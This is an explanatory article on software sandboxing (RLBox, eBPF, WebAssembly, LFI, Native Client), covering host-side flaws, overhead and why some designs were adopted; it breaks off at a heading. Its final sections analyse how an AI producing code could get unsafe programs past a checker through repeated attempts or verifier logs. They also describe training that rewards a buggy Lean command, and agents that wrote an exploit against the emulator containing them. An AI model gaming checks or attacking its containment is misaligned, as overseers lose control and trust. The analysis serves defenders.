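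Using both layers can add little overhead if each customer has one virtual machine with many checked sandboxes inside it. According to Narayan and colleagues, Wasmtime can create a sandbox in about 5 microseconds, far faster than a host can start a virtual machine. If a bug lets one sandbox read another, it exposes only data from the same customer. This arrangement doesn't help a program that needs a full operating system, as many agents' tasks do. The two layers also run on the same processor and memory chips, so a single hardware flaw could weaken both.

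## What harm can confined code still do?

Even if the checker, the compiler and the processor all work perfectly, confined code can still do harm in two ways. The host may use the code's results without checking them, or a permitted call may do more than the host's designers intended.

Suppose a browser uses a sandboxed library to decode images. The browser has an array of 40,000 bytes for the picture, starting at 0x50000000. The decoder returns the picture's length, and the browser writes a zero after the last byte to mark the end:

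```
length = decode(file)     runs in the sandbox
pixels[length] = 0        runs in the browser
```

For an ordinary picture, the length might be 39,000. But if a malicious image exploits a bug to take over the decoder, the decoder can return 1,000,000. The browser then writes the zero at 0x500F4240, which is 960,000 bytes past the end of its own array.

The browser made the write itself, at an address the attacker chose. A mask, a guard page or a protection key would not have prevented this, because the decoder never touched the browser's memory. CHERI would stop this particular write, because the browser's own pointer to the array has bounds. Three of the flaws that Rohlf found in Native Client's browser interfaces were of this kind.

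### Tainted values in Firefox

Firefox relies on dozens of third-party libraries, mostly written in C, to decode images, fonts, audio and video. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, a C++ framework for sandboxing such libraries. Firefox's developers had written the surrounding code assuming the libraries were trustworthy. Narayan and colleagues first tried to add the missing checks by hand, and discovered many of their mistakes only after building RLBox.

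RLBox gives every value that comes out of the sandbox a "tainted" type. A tainted integer takes up the same memory as an ordinary one, but the C++ compiler treats it as a different type. Firefox can copy it or do arithmetic with it, which produces another tainted value. It can't use the value in a condition or as an index into its own arrays until it has checked it. In simplified form:

```
tainted<int> length = invoke(decode, file)
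pixels[length] = 0           compiler error

int checked = length.verify(
    if 0 <= length < 40000: return length
    otherwise: stop)
pixels[checked] = 0          accepted
```

The programmer still has to write the check, but the compiler finds the places that need one. In six libraries, the compiler found 100 such places. Many could share a check, so 35 checks were enough, each only a few lines long.

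Pointers need less work because RLBox automatically ensures that a tainted pointer points into the sandbox. It also stops Firefox from giving sandboxed code pointers to Firefox's own memory, since these would help an attacker find Firefox's code. Converting a library took a little over two days on average.

RLBox first shipped in 2020, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac, where it confined the font library libGraphite. Mozilla sandboxed the library by compiling it to WebAssembly, and later did the same with an XML parser and audio code.

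The overhead came mostly from the sandbox itself. In a prototype that ran the six libraries in Native Client sandboxes, pages took 3% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 25%, but RLBox's own checks slowed image rendering by less than 1%. The WebAssembly version made libGraphite 85% slower. Narayan and colleagues judged that users wouldn't notice, because fonts account for little of the time a page takes to appear.

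### Checks that are present but wrong

RLBox can't verify that a check is correct. Narayan and colleagues assume the checks are correct, although they found writing them the hardest part of the conversion because the programmer has to understand what each value means.

One of the Firefox functions they reproduce shows how a check can go wrong. The JPEG library calls this function to skip input it doesn't need:

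```
if num_bytes > bytes_in_buffer:
    (wait for more input)
else:
    next_input_byte += num_bytes
```

The comparison can fail to keep the pointer inside the buffer because `num_bytes` is a signed number. A compromised library can pass −1,000,000, which is smaller than the number of bytes in the buffer, so it passes the comparison and Firefox moves its pointer a million bytes backwards. RLBox would make the programmer check `num_bytes`, but would accept this comparison as the check.

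Narayan and colleagues describe two ways to check a value from a confined library. Suppose Firefox is copying a row of pixels into its buffer, and the library supplies the row number. The programmer can check that the buffer has room for a full row at that position, or that the row number is within the image's height, as the library's documentation promises. The first check is safer because it directly protects Firefox's memory. If the height also came from the library, the second check only compares one untrusted number with another.

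A programmer can also remove the taint without any check by calling `unsafeUnverified`. This is reasonable for pixel colours, since any byte is a valid colour. The function's name at least makes these exceptions easy to find in a code review.

### Values that change after the check

Firefox and the library share some memory to avoid copying data back and forth. Suppose the current row number is in shared memory and Firefox's buffer has 100 rows:

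```
Firefox reads the row number           50, which passes the check
another sandbox thread changes it
Firefox reads the row number again     5,000,000, which it uses
```

This is called a double fetch. The check was correct, but Firefox checked one value and used another. The usual fix is to copy the value into the host's memory, then check and use only that copy. RLBox requires this for values in shared memory, and the compiler reports an error if the programmer tries to check them in place.

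Copying became impractical where Firefox read a value in several functions and changed it in between. For these cases, RLBox has a `freeze` operation, which makes a copy and then confirms at each use that the original hasn't changed. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that some double fetches may remain, because programmers must choose which values to freeze.

### Testing the host's side of the boundary

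V8's trusted code constantly reads objects from the sandboxed heap, and any of those reads could return a value that an attacker has changed. Few researchers had tested this kind of code systematically before Nils Bars and colleagues examined the V8 heap sandbox in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*.

Bars and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already corrupted the heap, whereas ordinary fuzzers vary the JavaScript program to test whether that can happen. Their tool, SbxBrk, intercepts V8's reads from the sandbox and sometimes flips bits in the value just before V8 uses it. If a change makes V8 run code it hadn't run before, the tool keeps that change and builds on it.

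SbxBrk found 19 security flaws. Google fixed 17 and marked the other two as duplicates. In a separate comparison of ten three-day runs, SbxBrk found six flaws. A version of Google's JavaScript fuzzer that the team adapted for the task found only one, which SbxBrk also found. The adaptation was simple, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The 19 flaws exclude cases where V8 only read outside the sandbox, because Google doesn't count these as breaches.

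Several of the flaws were double fetches. In one, V8 read an array's length to decide how many elements to sort, then read the length again to decide how large a buffer to create in trusted memory. If an attacker shrank the array between the two reads, V8 sorted past the end of the buffer.

Another flaw depended on the compiler. V8 wrote a table index into the sandbox and then immediately used it. An optimising compiler would probably keep the index in a register, where an attacker couldn't reach it. In the unoptimised build that Bars and colleagues tested, V8 read the index back from the sandbox, so an attacker could change it before that read. A programmer can't tell from the source code whether the compiled program will read the index back. When the team built V8 with two versions of the same compiler, released about six months apart, 2.84% of the source lines that read memory compiled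 to a different number of reads.

Bars and colleagues suggest testing Firefox in the same way, because RLBox's tainted types already mark where untrusted values enter. Such tests could find some of the incorrect checks that the compiler accepts.

### Permitted calls that do too much

A permitted call can be dangerous if it comes at the wrong time. Firefox's JPEG code has an error handler that returns to a position Firefox saved earlier. If a compromised library calls the handler before Firefox has saved a position, Firefox jumps to whatever address is in the memory reserved for it. RLBox lets Firefox withdraw permission for a call when the library doesn't need it, and Firefox now keeps the saved position where the library can't change it.

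Outside browsers, WebAssembly programs usually reach files and other services through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). A host that uses Wasmtime can give a program access to chosen directories and decide whether it may change the files in each. Suppose it provides two:

```
/config    files are read-only
/output    files are writable
```

The program couldn't write to `/config/settings` directly, but it could create a hard link, a second name for the same file, at `/output/settings` and write to the file under that name. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58494 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Wasmtime checked the program's permissions on the directories but not whether the file permissions matched. Wasmtime's handling of file renames had the same flaw. The entry, published in July 2026, lists fixes for four release series.

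Two months earlier, Wasmtime's developers had fixed another way around the same restriction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) explains that a program could empty a read-only file by opening it with only the truncate option. The Bytecode Alliance's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026) rated the flaw high severity. In both cases, the program could destroy the host's data without any invalid memory access. The string-handling flaws that Wasmtime's developers fixed in April were also in code that passes data across the sandbox boundary.

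Other calls can use up the host's resources. A program could request so many random bytes from WASI that the host ran short of memory. Wasmtime added limits on such requests in February 2026, but they are off by default so that existing programs keep working, according to the release notes in the Bytecode Alliance's *github bytecodealliance/wasmtime v41.0.4* (2026).

These flaws broke rules that are easy to state, such as "no call may change a read-only file." Developers could test every file operation against that rule, or try to prove that none breaks it, without knowing what any program is for.

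### eBPF helpers that trust their arguments

Huang and colleagues explain that eBPF's helper functions generally don't check their own arguments. Instead, the verifier checks them against a short description of what each helper accepts. For example, the description of a helper that converts text to a number lists a pointer to the text and the text's size, so the verifier rejects a program that passes "hello" with a size of 100.

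For the helper behind CVE-2021-4204, described earlier, the description listed no size, so the verifier skipped the check.

The verifier also doesn't deeply inspect the data a program passes to a helper. In 2023, Jia and colleagues passed a helper a structure that contained a null pointer. The verifier accepted the program, and the kernel crashed when the helper followed the pointer. Kernel developers later determined that an attacker could use the same bug to read any kernel memory.

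Confining the eBPF program more tightly would not solve this, because helpers need access to the kernel's memory to do their work. *MOAT* (2023) describes a system that isolates eBPF programs with protection keys and checks at run time that helper arguments are within their expected ranges. *SafeBPF* (2024) presents a sandbox that gives programs copies of kernel objects. When a program calls a helper, the sandbox substitutes the original object, which prevents attacks that pass an object of the wrong type. Neither method helps if the helper mishandles a valid argument.

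### Corruption inside the sandbox

The malicious image in the first example took over the decoder through a memory bug, and confinement does not prevent such bugs. WebAssembly can make them easier to exploit. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can make a program's constants read-only, but everything in WebAssembly's linear memory is writable. The review *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) concludes that compiling unsafe C programs to WebAssembly increases the risk of memory attacks, because WebAssembly and its compilers lack some common protections.

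Daniel Lehmann and colleagues showed the danger in 2020 in *Everything Old is New Again*. They compiled an image library with a known bug to WebAssembly and used it in a web page. A malicious image overflowed a buffer and replaced some HTML elsewhere in linear memory with a script. The page used the returned HTML without checking it, so the script ran. The attack stayed within WebAssembly's memory and followed its rules for calls, but it still gave the attacker control of the page.

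How much an attacker gains depends on what the library produces. A compromised image decoder can at worst display the wrong images, according to Narayan and colleagues. But Firefox also uses the zlib library to decompress web pages, and an attacker who takes over zlib can rewrite a page's JavaScript.

Corruption can also last from one task to the next if the host reuses the sandbox. Narayan and colleagues' prototype therefore used separate sandboxes for different libraries, websites and types of content. A new sandbox for every image would have been safer, but they found the overhead too high, so one malicious image could still alter or leak other images from the same site. For fonts, where the overhead was acceptable, Firefox creates a new sandbox each time.

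### Accepted programs that do the wrong thing

A program can also do harm without an attacker or any memory corruption. Suppose an administrator writes an eBPF filter to block port 22, which is used for remote logins. Packets store the port as two bytes with the larger part first, but most processors expect the smaller part first:

```
bytes in the packet           00 16
port number                   0x0016 = 22
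as the processor reads it     0x1600 = 5,632
```

If the programmer forgets to swap the bytes, the filter blocks port 5,632 and lets remote logins through. The verifier accepts the filter with or without the swap, because both versions read the same two bytes after the same bounds check. The kernel then acts on the filter's result, much as the browser used the decoder's length without checking it.

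Some mistakes of this kind break general rules that a compiler or checker can enforce without knowing what the program is for, such as a rule that programs must test return values. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a tool for translating eBPF programs into Rust, reports 137 places in 115 programs where the program ignored a helper's return value and so would not notice a failed call. The verifier checks that the helper may write to a buffer, but not that the program checks whether the write succeeded before using the buffer. The worst bug the tool found exposed about 4 KB of kernel memory to ordinary software for each filename the program handled.

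The port filter is different because nothing is wrong with the code itself. Another administrator might want to block port 5,632. To find the mistake, a checker would need a specification, such as "drop a packet if and only if its destination port is 22". For a rule this short, testing all 65,536 ports would be enough. Zheng and colleagues' repair experiment likewise needed separate tests to catch programs that passed the verifier but did the wrong thing.

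Specifications are harder to write when the goal is less definite. Linux now lets eBPF programs act as schedulers, which decide which task the processor runs next. A scheduler can pass the verifier and still leave a task waiting forever, so the kernel has a timer that removes the scheduler if a task that is ready to run waits too long, by default 30 seconds. But a scheduler that runs a task for a millisecond every 29 seconds never triggers the timer. To reject that scheduler, someone would have to specify how much processor time each task should get, which is different for a video call and an overnight backup.

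## What does confinement cost in speed, and did the cost decide adoption?

A sandbox slows untrusted code with guards, delays its start while the checker runs, adds time to calls to and from the host, and uses memory. Native Client's guards slow code only a little, yet Google abandoned it in favour of WebAssembly, which is usually slower. Speed therefore can't fully explain which designs people adopted.

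### Why guards slow some programs more than others

Guards add instructions, which make programs larger as well as slower. Sehr and colleagues found that programs from SPEC 2000, a standard set of benchmarks, grew by about 20% under Native Client on ARM. Guards and the no-ops that pad bundles each accounted for roughly half of this growth. On x86-64, Yedidia puts the average growth at 62%.

Larger code can slow a program because less of it fits in the processor's cache. Google's engineers saw this with crafty, a chess program that ran 12% slower in 32-bit Native Client. The part of the processor that fetches instructions was idle for 83% of cycles, up from 49%. Another program, mcf, which spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, slowed by less than 1%.

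Most fast processors run instructions out of order, so they can execute a guard while another instruction waits, but Intel's Atom 330 ran them in order. The 64-bit version of Native Client slowed the crafty benchmark by 29% on an out-of-order Core 2 and by 51% on the Atom, although the Atom's smaller caches may also have contributed to the larger slowdown.

LFI avoids many guard instructions altogether. The ADD guard described earlier takes two processor cycles, but an ordinary ARM64 load can do the same addition while it computes its address:

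```
original    ldr x0, [x1]
guarded     ldr x0, [x21, w1, uxtw]
```

The guarded load runs as fast as the original, but a load with an extra offset needs one more instruction. The 2024 version of LFI also reserved five of ARM64's 31 general registers, but Yedidia found that this had little effect on speed.

### The published figures

The table gives average slowdowns compared with ordinary compiled code, except in the last row. The 2019 figures are from *Not So Fast* by Abhinav Jangda and colleagues, who ran SPEC programs as WebAssembly in two browsers. The 2026 figures are from Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) Target for x86-64*, a proposal to LLVM's developers.

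| Design | Year | Processor | Benchmark | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFI design | 1993 | DECstation (MIPS) | SPEC 92 and others | 4.3%; 21.8% with reads guarded |
| Native Client, 32-bit x86 | 2009 | Intel x86 | SPEC 2000 | About 5% |
| Native Client, x86-64 | 2010 | Intel Core 2 Quad | SPEC 2000 | 6.9%, without read guards |
| Native Client, ARM | 2010 | Cortex-A9 | SPEC 2000 | 5.2%, without read guards |
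| WebAssembly in browsers | 2019 | Intel x86-64 | SPEC 2006 and 2017 | 45% in Firefox; 55% in Chrome |
| WebAssembly outside browsers | 2024 | Apple M1 | Seven SPEC 2017 programs | 18% with WAMR; 38% with wasm2c; 67% with Wasmtime |
| LFI, ARM64 | 2024 | Apple M1 | The same seven programs | 6.4% |
| LFI, ARM64 | 2025 | Apple M2 | SPEC 2017 | 6.9%; 1.6% without read guards |
| LFI, x86-64 | 2026 | Intel Core i7-13700K | SPEC 2017 | 7.9%; 3.8% without read guards |
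| eBPF after JIT compilation | 2025 | Eight cores | BMC | 3% fewer requests per second than the Rust version |

Most of these figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks, processors and guards differ. The choice of baseline also matters. The mcf benchmark took 105 seconds as an ordinary 64-bit program, 59.5 seconds as an ordinary 32-bit program and 60.3 seconds in 64-bit Native Client, which used 32-bit pointers and so fit more of the program's data in the cache. When Sehr and colleagues compared each benchmark with the faster of its two ordinary versions, Native Client's average overhead rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. They also warned that "nobody should expect to get 'average' performance".

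The three WebAssembly figures from 2024 differ because they come from different compilers. Wasmtime's Cranelift compiles quickly but optimises less than LLVM. The wasm2c tool translates WebAssembly into C, which an ordinary compiler then optimises. WebAssembly requires a read outside linear memory to trap even if the program never uses the result, so wasm2c prevents the C compiler from deleting unused reads. Removing this restriction cut the overhead from 37.5% to 20.8%, although the program no longer followed WebAssembly's rules exactly. Keeping the start of linear memory in a register reduced it further, to 15.7%. Yedidia, who ran these tests, also designed LFI, but the gap is probably too large for bias in the set-up to explain all of it.

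eBPF can't run SPEC programs, which are far too large and need features that it lacks. The BMC row uses the comparison with Rex described earlier. Rex has run-time checks of its own, so the comparison doesn't show how much slower eBPF is than unchecked native code. eBPF's main costs are the verifier's analysis at load time and its false rejections.

### Loading, switching and memory

Checking machine code is usually fast. At 30 MB per second, Google's original Native Client validator would take 1.7 seconds to check a 50 MB program, and RockSalt would take less. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) reports more than 500 MiB per second for LFI's checker, which would check the same program in about a tenth of a second. A WebAssembly host also has to compile the program. Only the more elaborate analyses, such as VeriWasm's, are slow enough to rule out some uses.

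Switching matters more when the host and the sandboxed code call each other often. Yedidia and Garfinkel measured it on a Pixel 7 phone:

| Operation | Cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 2 | 0.7 ns |
| Call into an LFI sandbox | 74 | 23 ns |
| Linux system call | 358 | 130 ns |
| Switch between processes | 15,770 | 6,807 ns |

At 10,000 calls per second, LFI's calls would take 0.23 milliseconds of each second. Process switches would take 68 milliseconds, or about 7% of the time, even with only one switch per call. LFI's guards slow the SPEC benchmarks by about the same percentage, so above this rate LFI would usually be faster than a separate process.

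Android encodes and decodes media in a separate process, which adds roughly 50% overhead to encoding audio with the libopus library, according to Yedidia and colleagues. On a Pixel 9, LFI slowed libopus decoding by 10.8% with full guards and by 2.9% without read guards. These figures are for different operations, but the difference in overhead is still substantial.

Native Client gained less from fast switching. A call to its 32-bit runtime on Linux took 156 nanoseconds, slightly longer than a simple system call, because changing segments is slow. Each program also ran in its own process, so communicating with the browser took longer still.

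Confinement makes program files larger and reserves address space. LFI made program files 8.3% larger on average, compared with 22% for WAMR. Each LFI sandbox reserves 4 GiB of address space, so about 65,000 fit in one process. The 64-bit version of Native Client needed so much unmapped space around each sandbox that fewer than 3,000 would have fitted. These reservations, like Wasmtime's, use up addresses but not physical memory.

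### Why Native Client lost to WebAssembly

Native Client's main attraction was its speed. Greg Morrisett, who later worked on RockSalt, told The Register in 2011 that Native Client's overhead of about 5% gave it a significant advantage over JavaScript. Google's Linus Upson said that some programs could run 10 to 100 times faster, because JavaScript engines handled vector arithmetic poorly.

Google announced Native Client in 2008, aiming to keep the web independent of particular browsers and operating systems, but other browser makers didn't adopt it. An executive at Unity, which makes software for building games, told The Register in 2011 that Native Client would let developers reach 20% of the browser market without a separate plug-in. Developers still needed another version of their programs to reach everyone else.

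In the first versions of Native Client, each compiled program also ran on only one type of processor, so developers had to compile separately for x86 and ARM. In 2013, Google released Portable Native Client (PNaCl), which let the same program run on different processors by distributing it in a form of LLVM's bytecode. Chrome translated the bytecode into machine code inside a sandbox and then validated the result, so it didn't have to trust the compiler the way it must with WebAssembly.

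Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had objections beyond portability. Its vice president of products, Jay Sullivan, told The Register (2010) that native apps were "little black boxes in a webpage", unlike web pages, whose parts can link to and interact with one another.

O'Callahan (2013), a Mozilla engineer, raised the more practical objections in *Blink, PNaCl, And Standards*. PNaCl had no open standard, so another browser maker would have had to adopt Google's code or study it to work out how PNaCl behaved. PNaCl programs reached graphics and other services through a set of interfaces called Pepper, much of which duplicated standard web interfaces. O'Callahan had told Google years earlier that this duplication would prevent Mozilla from adopting Native Client. Pepper also gave attackers more code to target, as PinkyPie's attack had shown.

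Peter Kasting, who worked on Chrome but not on PNaCl, replied that it was reasonable to release a large technology first and standardise it if people found it useful. O'Callahan answered that websites would come to depend on whatever Chrome did, so any later standard would have to copy Chrome's quirks. This argument is convincing for a system as large as PNaCl with Pepper, because other browser makers would have had to maintain all of it without having helped design it.

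Mozilla's alternative was asm.js, a restricted form of JavaScript into which a compiler could translate C programs. Any browser could run it, and browsers that recognised it could run it faster. WebAssembly took the same approach with a compact bytecode. O'Callahan (2017) noted that browsers implemented WebAssembly as part of their JavaScript engines and that it used existing web interfaces for almost everything. WebAssembly needed a trusted compiler. Native Client's design avoided this need, which was a major advantage, but it mattered less to browser makers because they already trusted a compiler for JavaScript.

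Steve Klabnik argues in *Is WebAssembly the Return of Java Applets & Flash?* that WebAssembly succeeded partly because it was small and followed the usual standards process, while its predecessors were too big and unstable. All major browsers supported WebAssembly by October 2017, according to Slashdot's *All Major Browsers Now Support WebAssembly*.

That May, Google had announced that it would phase out PNaCl. Nelson (2017), in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!*, cited PNaCl's low usage and lack of support in other browsers as reasons, but did not say that WebAssembly was faster. Developers had to give up some features at first because WebAssembly did not yet support threads, which Google's *(P)NaCl Deprecation Announcements* called crucial to PNaCl's most interesting uses.

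Removing Native Client took almost nine years. Google planned to remove PNaCl from ordinary web pages in early 2018 but kept it for Chrome apps and extensions. Google's *Chrome Archive* dates the end of general support for Native Client to June 2021. Support lasted longer on ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system. According to Google's *ChromeOS 132 Release Notes* (2025), the January 2025 release was the last to include Native Client for consumers. Some businesses and schools could keep using it until April 2026.

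### Where speed did influence adoption

Speed influenced adoption more where the alternative was a separate process. Yedidia and colleagues connect the spread of WebAssembly and eBPF in cloud computing and network software to the overhead of starting processes and switching between them. For the libraries that Firefox sandboxes with WebAssembly, Yedidia and Garfinkel estimate that starting a sandbox is about 100 times faster than starting a process, and switching is about 1,000 times faster. Fairly slow guards were therefore acceptable even in libraries that Firefox calls often.

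eBPF avoids the cost of a separate process too, but so do ordinary kernel modules, which run at full speed without having to satisfy a verifier. eBPF's advantages over them are that the verifier catches many mistakes before they can crash the machine, and that the kernel already includes everything needed to load a program. Administrators could benefit from both even though Linux stopped trusting the verifier with ordinary users' programs.

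LFI is meant to replace WebAssembly in uses where compatibility matters as much as speed. One test case, the video decoder dav1d, contains 234,001 lines of hand-written assembly, about 85% of its code. WebAssembly can't run that assembly, so a WebAssembly version would lose the optimisations that make the decoder fast. LFI can add guards to the assembly automatically, and doing so slowed dav1d by 6.6% on a Pixel 9.

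LFI has since reached LLVM's official releases. LLVM 22 supported it on ARM64, and the documentation for LLVM 23 also lists x86-64, although important parts of the x86-64 support were still missing. Google's developers had maintained the Native Client version of this technology outside LLVM for about ten years. LLVM removed its support for bundles in July 2025, partly because Native Client was obsolete, and LFI's developers then proposed adding a new version of bundle support.

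The source code for Android 17 includes the *LFI Runtime* and LFI's checker, the *LFI Verifier*. Yedidia and colleagues write that Android teams already use LFI, that Google Cloud is preparing tools for it, and that ChromeOS plans to use it too. Firefox's developers are considering replacing WebAssembly with LFI in library sandboxes because of WebAssembly's speed and compatibility limits.

Native Client failed mainly because other browsers didn't support it. A web program is much less useful if it runs in only one browser, and an overhead of only 5% could not make up for that. LFI doesn't face this obstacle in Android, because Google can compile a media library with LFI and include it without asking other companies to support the format.

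Speed explains much of the move from separate processes to sandboxes within one process, but little of WebAssembly's adoption over Native Client. WebAssembly had to be fast enough to improve on JavaScript, but beyond that, support from every major browser mattered more than another 40 percentage points of overhead. Speed may matter more in the choice between WebAssembly and LFI for sandboxing libraries, because one company can make that choice for its own product.

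## Can a small checker gate code written by AI?

A checker examines only the code, so in principle it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote it. In practice, a model can write far more programs than a person and use each rejection to revise its next attempt, so it is more likely to run into a rare flaw in the checker. But a model can also write the proofs that proof-carrying code requires.

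### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each program a model submits has the same small chance, *p*, of being an unsafe program that the checker accepts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one false acceptance in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
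|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

A million attempts is not many for a computer. RockSalt checks about a million instructions per second, so it could check a million programs of 1,000 instructions each in about 17 minutes. A model would take longer to write that many programs one by one, but it could write a generator that produces variations, as fuzzers do.

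Limiting the number of submissions wouldn't help much if the producer had its own copy of the checker. The source code of the eBPF verifier and the LFI checker is public, so a producer can test programs on its own machine and submit only the ones that pass.

If the checker is sound, the probability *p* that an attempt gets unsafe code past it is zero, and the number of attempts doesn't matter. A proof of soundness is therefore more useful against a producer that makes millions of attempts than against one that makes ten.

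### Why the attempts are not independent

Every attempt goes to the same checker. Suppose that 19 out of 20 checkers are sound and the other one wrongly accepts one program in 50,000. If we don't know which kind a host uses, the chance of a false acceptance on a single attempt is one in a million. The formula then gives a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance in a million attempts, but the real chance is only about 5%, because only a flawed checker can fail, and it almost certainly would by then.

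A producer that learns from its attempts is a greater risk to the host. One of the Cranelift flaws disclosed in October 2026 required a switch with more than about 256,000 destinations, which a randomly written program would almost never contain. A producer that started with 1,000 destinations and kept doubling the number would pass that threshold on the ninth doubling. Its later attempts are much more likely to succeed than its first, so no single value of *p* applies to all of them.

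The checker's error messages can speed up this search. At its most detailed setting, the eBPF verifier prints its record of the registers after every instruction. The models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment used this log to repair rejected programs. A producer looking for a flaw in the verifier could instead compare the log with the registers' actual values when the program runs, much as Sun and Su did.

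### Unsafe programs without any intent to escape

A model can also exploit a flaw by accident, simply by revising a program until the checker accepts it. Suppose the task is one that the checker handles badly, so that only one revision in 1,000 is both safe and accepted. Another one in 10,000 is unsafe but accepted because of a flaw, and the checker rejects the rest. If the model stops at the first acceptance, the chance that it has produced an unsafe program is

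0.0001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

The flaw affects only 0.01% of revisions but 9% of the programs the host runs. If the checker had accepted half of the revisions as safe programs, the same flaw would have affected about 0.02% of accepted programs. False rejections therefore raise the proportion of accepted programs that passed because of a flaw, in addition to wasting a programmer's time.

Training can have the same effect if it rewards a model when a checker accepts its output. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a language and proof assistant that many AI systems use to write proofs. Before version 4.20.0, the Lean command `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that Lean had properly checked. Training that rewarded this would have encouraged a model to use the command more often, even if nobody wanted it to cheat. The paper recommends the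 strictest available checking whenever a model is rewarded for passing.

### AI finds flaws in the Linux kernel

Models can now find flaws in large bodies of trusted code quickly and cheaply. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes AI agents searching the Linux kernel for flaws. In one run, the agents confirmed 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user root access, and wrote patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as roughly $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws in all.

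A Russian news report, OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), adds that the agents narrowed their search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. That is about one root-access flaw per 3,000 lines. At the same rate, the 300-line core of the LFI checker would have a one-in-ten chance of containing such a flaw, and the eBPF verifier's main file, at its March 2026 size, would contain about nine. These estimates are rough because the agents chose code where they expected to find flaws, and most kernel code does a different job from a checker.

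A sandboxed program could reach few of the 948 flaws, because it can't make most of the kernel calls that an ordinary user can. OpenAI also tried the exploits in the setup for Google's kernelCTF contest, which gives attackers access to less of the kernel. Only 21 of them gained root access there, according to OpenNET, but that is close to the 26 such exploits that contestants had demonstrated in all of 2026.

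While one agent was testing a suspected kernel flaw, QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment, kept crashing. The agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU and included the bug in its report. At the next stage, an agent wrote a working exploit for it. The agents were doing the work OpenAI had given them, but they produced an attack on the software meant to contain them.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

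OpenAI's agents also wrote patches, and people checked every exploit and patch. Other developers are also using AI to find and fix flaws. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per release, but Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the figures count fixes, so the rise doesn't mean new releases contain more flaws.

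Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed 481 of these flaws and found none that required an immediate patch across the industry. A few were urgent for particular systems, including one that let a guest virtual machine gain root access on its host.

The volume is a problem in itself. In September, a Tom's Hardware headline, *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, described maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". By November, the balance had improved in at least one part of the kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that the BPF code, which includes the verifier, received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports.

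Defenders have an advantage because they can search code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. An attacker needs only one remaining flaw, or one host that hasn't installed the fix. Frequent changes to the code also help the attacker, because defenders have to search again after each one. A small checker that rarely changes is much easier to search thoroughly than the eBPF verifier.

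Even so, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no flaws remain. The Bytecode Alliance sprint on Wasmtime found no new security flaws after its second week, but developers disclosed further critical flaws that October and December. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, and AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

### Models that write proofs

Models can now do much of the proof work that Necula and Lee had to do by hand. DafnyBench tests them on programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove that each program meets its specification. The benchmark removes the hints the proofs depend on, including loop invariants, and the model has to restore enough of them for the checker to accept the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate in the original study was about 68%. In a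 later test of newer models, the best one reached about 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

Models have also helped write much longer proofs. Paraskevopoulou, in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The article also mentions a 39,000-line Lean proof, written in less than a month, about the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs use references. Microsoft researchers used models to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in more than 100,000 lines.

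Paraskevopoulou's model could adapt an existing proof of a closely related result. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a memory manager had to handle data that programs can change. Such changes made a central assumption of the old proof false, so it couldn't simply be reused. The paper describes OpenAI's Codex as more of a collaborator than an independent prover, and concludes that models work best when a proof assistant checks small edits and people review what the proof means.

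Proof-carrying code is a good use for AI models because, if the proof checker is sound, the worst a bad proof can do is get a safe program rejected. In BCF, the kernel already checks proofs produced by an ordinary solver. A model could in principle supply proofs in the same format for cases the solver can't handle.

Writing a program, its specification and its proof from a plain-language description is much harder. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven open-weight models produced no verified Dafny programs when given only descriptions of 11 problems, and the best model solved six. On one part of VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust programs, published end-to-end success rates were 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 with one attempt per problem and 5.51% for GPT-5.5. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reached 7.79% in *Verified but Vacuous* with a system of seven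 agents, all running Opus 4.7. The methods differed too much for a fair comparison. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

### When the proof checker is wrong

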